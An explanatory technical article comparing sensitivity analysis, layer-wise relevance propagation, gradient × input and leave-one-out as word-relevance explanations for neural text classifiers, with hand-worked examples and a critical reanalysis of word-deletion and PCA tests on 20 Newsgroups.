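# Comparing explanation methods for neural text classifiers: sensitivity analysis, relevance propagation and principal-component views

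## What the three methods compute

A neural text classifier is a program that reads a document and returns a label, such as the topic of a newsgroup post or the sentiment of a film review. Training adjusts the program's numerical weights until its output fits labelled examples, so nobody has to write rules for the labels. The trained program can be accurate, but its output doesn't show which words led to a label. Explanation methods try to identify those words, usually by giving every word in the document a number. Two such methods, sensitivity analysis (SA) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), can give very different numbers for the same document and classifier. Researchers have used principal component analysis, a general statistical technique for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to see whether the numbers from SA and LRP have any structure.

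A network needs numerical input, so the first step replaces each word with an embedding, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. Training procedures such as word2vec give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) combine a document's embeddings into a matrix with one column per word and feed it to a convolutional network. The first layer slides filters along the text. At each position, a filter multiplies the embedding values of a few neighbouring words by its weights, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), replaces negative results with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A max-pooling layer then keeps only each filter's largest value across the document. A final linear layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these maxima.

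The scores can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, but the explanations start from the score before softmax because the probability of one class also depends on the scores of all the others. The user picks a target class, which can be the document's true class, the class the model predicted, or any other. The score of that class on the input x is f(x). The explanation method gives each dimension of each embedding a relevance for the target class, and a word's relevance is the sum over the dimensions of its embedding. A word's relevance depends on the target class, so the same word can support one topic and count against another.

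### Faithfulness and plausibility

A text with sensible words highlighted looks like a good explanation even if the classifier didn't use those words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does with an input, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose a classifier has learned to file posts under "motorcycles" when they contain one frequent contributor's signature, because that signature appears in many of the training posts. An explanation that highlights "engine" and "ride" would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would highlight the signature, which most readers would take for a mistake.

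Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there. They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who already knew what the model was doing would not need the explanation. They do not expect any method to be faithful on every input, since an explanation approximates a much larger computation and must lose something. They therefore prefer to describe methods by their degree of faithfulness rather than as faithful or unfaithful.

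Word scores also rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They report it as a working assumption of the field, without endorsing it. It fails wherever two words together have an effect that neither has alone, and a method that gives each word a single score then has to divide the joint effect between them somehow.

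### Sensitivity analysis

SA takes the slope of the class score with respect to each input variable and squares it. For variable d,

R(d) = (∂f/∂x_d)².

The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_d is the rate at which the score changes when x_d alone changes by a very small amount. The backward pass used in training also computes all these derivatives at once, so SA takes little compute. A word's relevance is the sum of its squared derivatives over the D embedding dimensions, which equals the squared length of its gradient vector. For example, a word with two embedding dimensions and derivatives of 1 and −2 has a relevance of 1 + 4 = 5, whatever its embedding values are.

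Squaring removes the sign, so an SA score can never mark a word as evidence against a class. The scores for a whole document add up to the squared length of the full gradient. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, the first study to apply LRP to text, that this total has no direct relation to the amount of evidence for the class. A score function can be steep where its value is low and flat where it is high.

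### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted to write the class score f(x) as a sum of relevances, one per input variable, with positive values for evidence in favour of the class and negative values for evidence against it. The requirement that the relevances add up to the score is called conservation, and they impose it at every layer from the output back to the input.

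The procedure first runs the network forward and records all its values. The output neuron of the target class then receives its own score as relevance, and the other output neurons receive zero. Each neuron j hands its relevance Rⱼ down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input i has the value xᵢ and the connection has the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and the neuron's total before the ReLU is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is the bias. The share of input i is

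Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

The relevance of an input that feeds several neurons is the sum of the shares it receives from them. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, and in a max-pooling layer the input with the largest value receives all of it.

This ε-rule is named after its stabilizer, a small number ε that limits the effect of near-cancellation. For example, contributions of 1 and −0.99 with no bias total 0.01, so without a stabilizer the inputs would get 100 and −99 times the neuron's relevance. With ε = 0.01, these factors fall to 50 and −49.5, which are still large, but they no longer grow without bound as the total shrinks.

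Biases and the stabilizer both disturb conservation. Bach and colleagues show that with ε = 0, the inputs of a neuron together receive Rⱼ·(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). The bias absorbs the remainder, or adds relevance if its sign is opposite to that of zⱼ. For example, if the score is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, it equals 1.5. The ε-rule gives the inputs 2 and 0.5, which add up to 2.5, and the bias accounts for the difference of −1. The 2016 text study avoids this discrepancy by dividing each bias and the stabilizer equally among the neuron's inputs. In the example, each input then receives −0.5 from the bias, so the relevances become 1.5 and 0, and conservation is exact. However, part of each word's score then comes from a constant unrelated to the word.

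### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis projects existing vectors onto a two-dimensional picture that preserves as much of their spread as possible. Unlike SA and LRP, it does not score words. In the text studies, each vector summarizes one document and is the sum of its word embeddings, each multiplied by the word's relevance. Because SA and LRP assign different relevances, they give different summary vectors for the same document and therefore different pictures.

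*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) explains the method. We can illustrate it with four imaginary documents whose two-dimensional summary vectors are (5, 3), (4, 4), (2, 0) and (1, 1).

1. Centre the data. The average vector is (3, 2), and subtracting it leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1).
2. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how far the dimensions vary together. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 10, as do those of the second, and the products of the two coordinates add up to 8. Dividing by one less than the number of documents gives variances of 10/3 and a covariance of 8/3.
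3. Find the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. Here the first direction is the diagonal (1, 1), with variance 6, and the second is (1, −1), with variance 2/3.
4. Work out each direction's share of the variance, which is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of them all. The first direction has 6 out of 6⅔, or 90%.
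5. Plot each document by its coordinates along the leading directions. On the first, the first two documents land at 2.12 and the other two at −2.12.

The arithmetic is the same with 300 dimensions, but the first two directions may hold only a modest share of the variance, and the plot omits the rest. Shlens also stresses that the method rests on the assumption that large variance in the data reflects interesting structure. The calculation does not use class labels; researchers colour the dots by class afterwards. If the colours separate, the summary vectors differ between classes along the directions of greatest spread. The plot does not show whether the relevance assigned to any particular word is correct. Embeddings of documents on different topics may also differ before any weighting, so a plot of relevance-weighted vectors should be compared with an unweighted one.

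### Three words by hand

The difference between SA and LRP shows in a network small enough to calculate on paper. Let a document have three words, each with an embedding of a single number, and let the score of the target class be

f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₃).

At x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 1, the first ReLU returns 2.5 and the second returns 1, so f = 5 − 3 = 2. The first two words are evidence for the class and the third is evidence against it.

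Two simpler methods serve as a comparison. Gradient × input multiplies the slope of the class score by the value of the input and, for a whole word, adds these products over the embedding dimensions. Leave-one-out removes a single word and records how much the class score falls. It is also called occlusion when the researcher sets the word's embedding to zero instead of cutting the word from the text. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that gradient × input needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while occlusion needs a separate forward pass for every word.

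The slopes of f at this point are 2, 2 and −3. SA squares them to get 4, 4 and 9. LRP with ε = 0 starts with the output's relevance of 2 and divides it in proportion to the contributions 5 and −3. The first hidden neuron gets 5/2 · 2 = 5 and the second gets −3/2 · 2 = −3. The first neuron's input was 2 + 0.5, so its relevance of 5 splits into 4 and 1 for the first and second words. The third word gets the whole −3. In leave-one-out, blanking the first word lowers the score from 2 to −2, blanking the second lowers it to 1, and blanking the third raises it to 5.

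| Method | First word (2) | Second word (0.5) | Third word (1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| LRP, ε = 0 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |

SA gives its highest score to the one word that counts against the class. It also scores the first two words equally, although one contributed four times as much as the other. Keeping the sign of the slope would fix the first problem but not the second, because SA does not account for the size of the input. The document summary vectors also differ. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the embeddings of three words with these scores, SA gives 4e₁ + 4e₂ + 9e₃, where the opposing word has the largest weight, and LRP gives 4e₁ + e₂ − 3e₃, where that word is subtracted.

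Conservation does not account for all of LRP's success here, because it fixes only the total, and the propagation rule determines how that total is divided among the words. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample, a rule for a linear classifier that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Applied to the three contributions above, it returns 1, 0.25 and 0.75. These values add up to 2, as they should, but the third word wrongly appears as support for the class.

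### When ε-LRP is gradient × input

The agreement between LRP and gradient × input in the table is an instance of a general result. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed that the two methods coincide in networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, as the stabilizer goes to zero and provided that the bias stays in the denominator zⱼ and absorbs its own share of the relevance. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gave another proof, which also shows where the equivalence fails.

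The argument works backward through the layers. At the output, the relevance is f, the total there is also f, and the two cancel: an input with value xᵢ and weight wᵢ gets xᵢwᵢ, which is its value times its slope. Now suppose that every neuron j in some layer already has a relevance equal to its value aⱼ times the slope of the score with respect to aⱼ. The ε-rule with ε = 0 then gives an input i of that layer

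Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ.

The chain rule for the slope has the same form, with the derivative of the activation function in place of the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ. For a ReLU the two are equal, since both are 1 when the neuron is active (aⱼ = zⱼ) and 0 when it is inactive. The sum is therefore the slope of the score with respect to xᵢ, and Rᵢ is gradient × input one layer further down. The same argument covers convolutions, which are linear layers that reuse their weights. In max-pooling, LRP assigns all relevance to the largest input, which matches the slope of 1 for that input and 0 for the others. The argument therefore applies at every layer down to the embeddings.

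*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, states the identity only for networks without biases. The proofs do not need that restriction. In the single-neuron example with the bias of −1, the ε-rule and gradient × input both give 2 and 0.5. Without biases, the relevances also add up to the score. The survey states this property of gradient × input only for linear models, but it holds for every ReLU network without biases, including the three-word network, which is not linear.

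Several ordinary choices break the identity.

- Dividing the biases among the inputs changes the scores, from 2 and 0.5 to 1.5 and 0 in the single-neuron case. A nonzero stabilizer changes them too, though only a little while ε is small next to the totals. With ε = 0.01 and the plain ε-rule, the three words get 3.96, 0.99 and −2.96.
- Other activation functions have a ratio that differs from their slope. For the hyperbolic tangent at z = 2 the ratio is 0.48 and the slope 0.07. The sigmoid function is worse, because it returns 0.5 at zero: at z = 0.01 its ratio is about 50 and its slope 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful explanations in networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, and they suspect these exploding ratios.
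- Other propagation rules divide the relevance differently. The γ-rule, which *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) describes, gives extra weight to positive connections and coincides with gradient × input only at γ = 0. With γ = 1 throughout, the three words get 2.29, 0.57 and −0.86. The total is still 2, and the opposition of the third word has shrunk to less than a third.
- Multiplication between signals, as in the gates of recurrent networks and the attention layers of transformers, falls outside the proof and needs rules of its own.

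Even the same rule can give different results in different programs. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen (2023) ran the α-β rule, a variant that handles positive and negative contributions separately, on a network with one input of 1, one weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25. With α = 1, the innsight package returned a relevance of 0.75 and the innvestigate package returned 1. According to Koenen, this is probably because innvestigate counts the negative bias among the positive contributions. A complete description of an LRP experiment therefore includes the rule, the treatment of biases and preferably the software.

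The 2016 newsgroup classifier has a convolution, ReLUs, max-pooling and a linear layer, and its LRP explanations use the ε-rule. Because of the identity, this LRP differs from gradient × input only in dividing biases equally and adding a stabilizer of 0.01. Comparing it with SA is therefore close to comparing two uses of the same gradient, and how close depends on the size of the biases.

LRP also shares a weakness with gradient methods. Shrikumar and colleagues object to gradients because an inactive ReLU has a slope of zero even when its inactivity carries information. For example, at x = 2 the ReLU in f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is inactive and the score is 1. Gradient × input and LRP's ε-rule both give x a relevance of 0, and the ε-rule assigns the whole score to the bias. But setting x to 0 activates the ReLU and lowers the score to 0, so leave-one-out gives x a relevance of 1.

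Leave-one-out is a separate method that happens to agree with the other two in the three-word network, because no deletion there moves a neuron across the kink of its ReLU. The methods also differ under max-pooling. Suppose the score is the larger of two values, 3 and 2.9. LRP and gradient × input assign 3 to the larger value and 0 to the smaller, but deleting the larger lowers the score by only 0.1, since the smaller takes its place. A long document with many words on the same topic has many such substitutes. Leave-one-out can also assign more than the whole score when the effect of one word depends on another. In Sarpong and Commey's running example, the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), deleting either word takes the score from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each word 1, which adds up to twice the score.

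No choice of scores avoids this entirely. Ancona and colleagues considered the strict requirement that, for every set of words, the relevances add up to the change in score when the whole set is removed. The methods they compared, including ε-LRP, gradient × input and occlusion, all meet it only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and then they all give the same answer. A very shallow classifier of film reviews nearly met this condition, since each word contributed almost independently of its context. The choice between these methods hardly matters in such a model, but SA still differs from them because it leaves out the input's value.

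### Slopes and contributions

Ancona and colleagues illustrate this last difference with an investment example. A model predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An investor deciding where to put one more dollar should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, they contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final $115,000, so the first ranks higher. (The paper gives the second contribution as $1,000, which is inconsistent with its total.) Both rankings are correct, but they are not interchangeable.

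SA shows where a small change in the input would affect the score, but not whether the score would rise or fall. LRP shows how much each word contributed to the score. SA can capture the model's slope exactly, but it does not estimate contributions. The slope is less suited to text than to images. A photograph can become slightly brighter, but a document either contains a word or does not, and a tiny shift in an embedding usually corresponds to no actual word. Deleting a word is a large change, so word-deletion experiments measure something closer to what LRP computes than to what SA computes.

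## Deleting words from newsgroup posts

In 2016 Arras and colleagues ran the first comparison of SA and LRP on text, using a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. They deleted the words that each method ranked as most or least relevant, then classified the posts again. The extended 2017 study added a third deletion test, two more networks and a linear classifier. LRP outperformed SA throughout, and Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, took the result as quantitative confirmation that LRP gives more informative heatmaps. The tests support a narrower conclusion, because much of LRP's lead probably comes from the sign of its scores.

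### The posts and the classifier

The data come from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of posts to twenty online discussion groups, including sci.space, sci.med and rec.motorcycles. Arras and colleagues used a version that splits the posts by date into 11,314 for training and 7,532 for testing. They removed headers, punctuation and numbers and kept at most the first 400 words of each post.

The network has 800 filters, each covering two neighbouring words, and reads 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings, which training leaves unchanged. It classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly, compared with 83.0% for the best published result the team knew of. In the extended study, Arras and colleagues also trained networks with filters one and three words wide, which reached 79.79% and 79.75%. A linear classifier (a support vector machine) that uses only weighted word counts reached 80.10%. The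 team attributes this to the newsgroups differing enough in vocabulary for a linear model to separate them.

The network is small by later standards, and the task suits word scores unusually well. If a classifier based on word counts does as well as a network that processes pairs of words, most of the evidence is probably in single words. A method that works on these posts could still fail on texts where the label depends on negation or word order.

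### Heatmaps and word lists

A heatmap colours each word of a text by its relevance. Both studies use the same example, sci.space post 61393, which also resembles a medical post because it contains words such as "sickness", "distress" and "weightlessness". For target classes other than rec.motorcycles, Arras and colleagues found that LRP gave the word "ride" a strongly negative relevance, while SA highlighted it faintly in the same colour as the words that support the class. A reader of the SA heatmap therefore cannot tell that "ride" is evidence for a different group.

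Samek and colleagues show what appears to be the same post, with "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as evidence against sci.med, which they call the correct class. The 2016 paper, however, places its example in sci.space. If the post is the same, the three words point to the correct group, whereas Samek and colleagues suggest that they contradict a correct decision.

To compile the word lists, Arras and colleagues scored every test post for one target class at a time and collected the words with the highest relevance. In a preprint of the extended study, they list "spacecraft" (11.0), "orbit" (10.8) and "NASA" (8.6) as LRP's top words for sci.space. The sci.med list begins with "symptoms" (7.3) and the comp.graphics list with "Graphics" (6.9). Some listed words never occur in the training posts, but the network can still respond to them because their embeddings resemble those of words that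 do.

These lists look sensible, but no more so than SA's. The published version prints both, and Arras and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between them. They note that the lists contain only the highest scores from thousands of posts and so hide differences within a single post. To measure those differences, they compared the top words under SA and LRP in 1,165 posts from the three groups. The two methods chose the same top word in 81.9% of the posts. They agreed on the top two words in 42.6%, the top three in 15.8% and the top four in 4.0%.

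The word lists for the support vector machine show that sensible-looking words are not proof of a faithful explanation. For sci.space, the lists include the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho", which the team counts against the classifier. But 79.1% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" in the training data are in sci.space posts, so the name is a useful feature for a linear classifier. LRP on a linear model multiplies each input by its weight and adds a share of the bias, so even names that look odd to a reader reflect what this classifier relies on.

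### The three deletion tests

A word-deletion test measures how well an explanation method works, rather than leaving that to a reader's impression. If a method has found the words the classifier relies on, removing them should change the classification more than removing random words. Arras and colleagues took the idea from image classification, where researchers had overwritten patches of a picture in order of relevance.

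They scored the words of each intact post once, sorted them by relevance and deleted up to 50, reclassifying the post as they went. They deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero, which left the other words in their original positions. They used only the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words. As a baseline, they deleted random words and averaged the accuracy over ten runs, across which the standard deviation was below 0.0141.

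Words missing from the word2vec vocabulary were already zero vectors, so random deletion sometimes changes nothing. A second random baseline that skipped these words gave almost the same results. The training posts therefore also contained isolated zero vectors, but probably not fifty in one post. Deleting that many words can distort the test because the input no longer resembles text.

The tests differ in their starting posts, the target class and the order of deletion.

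| Test | Starting posts | Target class | Words deleted first | Sign of a good ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Correctly classified | True class | Highest relevance | Accuracy falls quickly |
| Second | Misclassified | True class | Lowest relevance | Accuracy rises quickly |
| Third | Misclassified | Predicted class | Highest relevance | Accuracy rises quickly |

Accuracy starts at 100% in the first test, which uses only correctly classified posts, and at 0% in the other two, which use only misclassified ones. The first test is used to find words that support the right label, and the second to find words that count against it. The third, which only the extended study includes, is used to find words that support the wrong label. Samek and colleagues report that their accuracy curve is based on 4,154 posts. These are probably the correctly classified posts among the 4,963, which would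 leave 809 for the second and third tests.

Deleting words according to their LRP relevance changed accuracy the most in all three tests. In the first, deleting the words with the highest SA relevance lowered accuracy much faster than random deletion, but clearly more slowly than deleting those with the highest LRP relevance. In the second, deleting the words with the lowest LRP relevance raised accuracy, while deleting those with the lowest SA relevance had less effect than random deletion.

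The tests use only the order in which a method ranks the words, so, as Arras and colleagues point out, squaring the length of a word's gradient makes no difference to the result. The tests also don't measure conservation, since doubling every LRP score would break it but leave every deletion curve unchanged. They can also penalise a method whose scores are close together. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) attributes its own method's weaker results in such tests to dense heatmaps, in which a little noise is enough to change the ranking.

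The ranking of explanation methods may also change with the number of words deleted. Ancona and colleagues give an example using an image of a handwritten digit, in which they compared occlusion with integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope along a straight path from a blank input to the real one and multiplies the average by the input. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients had the larger effect. They interpret this to mean that occlusion measures each pixel alone, while integrated gradients better captures the joint effect of many pixels.

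### What the missing sign explains

The second test requires scores below zero, which SA cannot produce. Arras and colleagues report that the lowest SA scores in these posts are mostly zeros. This is because max-pooling passes a slope from each filter only to the two words where the filter's response is largest, so a word outside all of these windows has no slope. Blanking such a word usually leaves every maximum unchanged. Random deletion sometimes removes an influential word, so it changes the accuracy more.

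This is a success by SA's own standard, since a low score means that small changes to the word have little effect. Words that count against the class can have steep slopes and so rank near the top for SA. The second test deletes the lowest-ranked words first, so it reaches those words late. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the result is partly due to LRP's signed scores.

A test that suits SA better would delete the words or features with the smallest scores and rate a method higher the less the accuracy changes. Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues ran such a test in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (2018), using a convolutional classifier of Yelp reviews. Instead of words, they removed the embedding dimensions with the smallest absolute scores. For negative reviews, accuracy after 150 removals was 94% with random choices, 96.6% with a gradient method and 99.7% with LRP, so both methods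 identified unimportant features better than chance.

The sign also matters in the first test, where deleting the top-ranked words should lower the class score. In the three-word network calculated by hand, SA gave its highest score to the word that counts against the class. Deleting that word raises the class score from 2 to 5, whereas deleting LRP's top word lowers it to −2. Likewise, when SA ranks an opposing word highly in a newsgroup post, deleting it doesn't weaken the correct label and may even strengthen it.

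SA nevertheless beat random deletion easily in the first test. Gradient length must therefore identify influential words, and in correctly classified posts many of these presumably support the correct class. The large overlap in top words is consistent with this. The third test also starts from the top of the ranking, so it does not depend on SA's zeros. But misclassified posts may contain more conflicting evidence than correctly classified ones, and a method that cannot distinguish support from opposition would then waste more deletions.

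Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) later measured the effect of the sign directly on a different kind of model. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, they tested RoBERTa, a transformer, on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They masked random portions of the text during training so that masked inputs would be familiar to the model. They then masked the highest-ranked words step by step, recalculating the scores after each step because a word can become more important once another is gone. Their measure is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for masking by relevance, which is negative when the method does worse than random.

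| Method | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Length of the gradient | – | 12.2 |

Keeping the sign of the scores tripled the result for leave-one-out. Part of the gain arises because signed scores let the test delete words that support a label and keep those that oppose it, which can push the model into predicting the opposite label. Absolute scores don't distinguish the two kinds of word. Madsen and colleagues therefore say that comparing signed with absolute scores might be unfair, and leave the judgement to the reader. They add that most papers do not separate positive from negative contributions, and that often you can learn how a study treated the sign only by reading its code.

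The 2016 study has this problem because it compares a signed method with an unsigned one. Some recent evaluations state how they treat negative scores. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a study of language models that reason in text, uses two deletion measures. One ranks words by their signed scores, and the other first replaces all negative scores with zero.

### How a signed gradient might have done

Arras and colleagues compared SA with LRP but not with gradient × input, which would have been the most informative baseline. Like LRP, gradient × input keeps the sign and accounts for the input's size. In this network the two methods differ only in the shared biases and the stabilizer, so any gap between their results would have come from those.

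That gap would probably have been small. Sharing the bias of a two-word filter gives each word half, so this alone does not change which of the two ranks higher, although it can change the ranking of words from different windows. How often that happens depends on the size of the biases, which the studies do not report. Unless the biases are large, gradient × input would have removed most of LRP's lead over the gradient baseline in all three tests.

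The design of a deletion test also favours gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the method as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and the newsgroup tests make that same change when they delete words by setting their embeddings to zero. The estimate is only approximate, since a different pair of words can produce a filter's maximum after a deletion.

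A word has 300 slopes, one for each embedding dimension. Multiplying each slope by its embedding value before summing gives the change along the line between the word and a blank. Restoring the signs of the slopes without this multiplication would not have been enough, because their plain sum describes what happens when all 300 values rise by the same amount, a direction with no particular meaning for the word.

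Xiong and colleagues used this signed gradient, under the name SA, and compared it with LRP. They removed the embedding dimensions with the highest relevance for the true class, this time expecting accuracy to fall. For positive Yelp reviews, accuracy after removing 50 dimensions was 44.5% with LRP, 98% with the signed gradient and 99.5% with random choices. For negative reviews, random choices lowered accuracy the most. After 150 removals, accuracy was 95.65% with LRP, 98.05% with the signed gradient and 92.35% with random choices.

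Removing whole filters produced a much smaller gap between LRP and the signed gradient. After seven removals on Yelp, accuracy was 59.7% with LRP, 63% with the signed gradient and 99.3% with random choices. A filter has a single output, so its slope has a clear meaning without multiplication, which may be why the signed gradient did almost as well as LRP.

These results suggest that both the sign and the size of the input contribute to LRP's lead. They give no independent reason to prefer LRP's backward redistribution to gradient × input in a network of this kind. Arras and colleagues attribute LRP's superiority to its ability to separate supporting from opposing words, which gradient × input can also do. The argument depends on the architecture, however. In the RoBERTa results, signed gradient × input did worse than random masking and worse than the length of the gradient, which ranks words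 exactly as SA does.

### Words that depend on each other

Xiong and colleagues argue that word deletion ignores the linguistic dependencies between words, and that removing one word can also change the contribution of others in the same phrase, sentence or document. When that happens, the drop in accuracy measures more than the deleted word's own contribution. Suppose a filter responds to a pair of words with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and both inputs are 1, so the response is 1. Deleting either word reduces the response to 0 and deleting the other afterwards changes nothing, so the word deleted first gets all the credit for a response that needed both.

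The newsgroup results partly support this objection. When Arras and colleagues deleted the top words from correctly classified posts, accuracy fell more steeply in the networks with two-word and three-word filters than in the one with single-word filters. They suggest that, with wider filters, deleting a word also makes the meaning of its neighbours less clear, and they take the difference as weak evidence that these filters respond to phrases. But LRP also outperformed SA in the network with single-word filters, where deleting a word cannot change how a filter responds to its neighbours. Dependencies within a phrase therefore affect how steeply accuracy falls, but they do not explain LRP's advantage over SA.

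Xiong and colleagues' alternative has a similar weakness. Removing one embedding dimension changes every word in the document at once, and readers can rarely name what a single dimension means. Removing a filter is closer to removing a phrase, since each filter in their network responds to three to five consecutive words. They did not run word deletion on the same classifiers, so their experiments do not show whether it would have ranked the methods differently.

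Their study chooses a better target than the newsgroup tests do. Accuracy depends on which class has the highest score, while a relevance explains the score of one class. Suppose the true class scores 4 and its closest rival 3. One word contributes 2 to both scores, and another contributes 1.5 to the true class alone. The first word has the higher relevance for the true class, but deleting it leaves the scores at 2 and 1, so the label stays the same. Deleting the second word leaves them at 2.5 and 3, which changes the label. A test that measures accuracy can therefore make a correct ranking of contributions to one class look poor.

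Xiong and colleagues ranked features by the difference between their relevance for the true class and for a chosen rival. They tested this on 415 consumer complaints that their network had correctly labelled "bank account or service". When they removed the ten filters with the highest LRP relevance for that class, 93 complaints kept the correct label and 69 moved to "credit card". When they instead ranked the filters by the difference between the two classes, only 16 kept the correct label and 317 moved to "credit card". The same procedure with the signed gradient moved 290, so the gradient came close to LRP once both methods used signed scores and a specific rival class.

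## Plotting documents by their principal components

The deletion tests use only the order of the relevance scores, but the newsgroup studies also included a test that uses their size. Each post was represented by a document summary vector, the relevance-weighted sum of its word embeddings, to check whether posts on the same topic ended up close together. Posts grouped by topic most clearly with LRP, and Arras and colleagues took this as a sign that its explanations are semantically more meaningful than those of SA. However, every weight depends on the target class, so a vector can reveal which class the network predicted even if the weights are a poor guide to which words matter.

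### From word scores to a point

Let xₜᵢ be the value of word t in embedding dimension i, and let Rₜᵢ be the relevance of that value. A document summary vector comes in two versions. The word-level version gives each word a single weight Rₜ, the sum of its relevances over all dimensions:

dᵢ = Σₜ Rₜ · xₜᵢ.

The dimension-level version, which the studies call element-wise, keeps a separate weight for every dimension:

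dᵢ = Σₜ Rₜᵢ · xₜᵢ.

For example, a word with the embedding (2, 1) and relevances of 3 and −1 for some target class has a total relevance of 2, so it adds (4, 2) to the word-level vector and (6, −1) to the dimension-level vector. If the relevances for another class are −1 and 3, the total is still 2 and the word adds the same (4, 2) at word level, but it adds (−2, 3) at dimension level. Arras and colleagues expect dimension-level weighting to help with words that have several meanings, because the vector retains only the part of the embedding that mattered for the class.

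The studies then scale each vector to length one and apply principal component analysis. The scaling keeps a post's length and the size of its class score from affecting its position. The target class is always the one the network predicted. Dot colours show the true topic, with the twenty newsgroups merged into five or six broad categories. Two baseline weightings need no classifier. Uniform weighting just adds up the embeddings, and TFIDF favours words that are rare in the collection.

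### The newsgroup plots

In the 2016 study, Arras and colleagues found that word-level SA and LRP weights gave plots of similar quality, both better than the plot from uniform weights. With dimension-level weights, the clusters were slightly better separated for SA and clearly separated for LRP.

They also tried SA without the final squaring, so that a word's weight was the length of its gradient. The clusters became dense and partly overlapped. Squaring lets a few words dominate the sum: if two words have gradients of length 1 and 3, their weights are in the ratio 1:9 with squaring and 1:3 without it. Unlike the deletion curves, the plot therefore depends partly on whether the lengths are squared, although both versions measure sensitivity.

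The extended study repeated the plots with six categories. Dimension-level LRP again produced clear clusters. Word-level LRP and both versions of SA produced looser bundles, and the two baselines showed no such structure. For the support vector machine, whose summary vectors have one coordinate per vocabulary word instead of 300 embedding dimensions, LRP and SA both gave a partly cross-shaped layout.

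### The explanatory power index

Scatter plots from different methods are hard to compare by eye, so Arras and colleagues also measured the clustering in all dimensions. Their explanatory power index is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each document the most common label among its K closest documents.

1. Calculate the summary vector of every test post, with the predicted class as the target, and scale it to length one.
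2. Split the posts at random into two halves, and classify each post in one half by its K nearest neighbours in the other.
3. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the accuracy for each K.
4. Report the highest of these averages.

The labels are presumably the true topics, since the index also covers uniform and TFIDF weights, which involve no network predictions. The team dropped 25 posts that had at most one word left after preprocessing.

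| Weights | One-word filters | Two-word filters | Three-word filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, dimension level | 0.8045 | 0.8076 | 0.8034 |
| SA, dimension level | 0.7924 | 0.7993 | 0.7931 |
| LRP, word level | 0.7792 | 0.7847 | 0.7793 |
| SA, word level | 0.7773 | 0.7767 | 0.7739 |
| *Network's own accuracy* | *0.7979* | *0.8019* | *0.7975* |

TFIDF weights on the same embeddings gave 0.6816 and uniform weights 0.6208. Weighting by relevance therefore improves the vectors greatly, but either SA or LRP gives most of the improvement. In the network with two-word filters, LRP scored higher than SA by 0.0083 at the dimension level and 0.0080 at the word level. The standard deviations over the ten splits were between 0.0041 and 0.0053.

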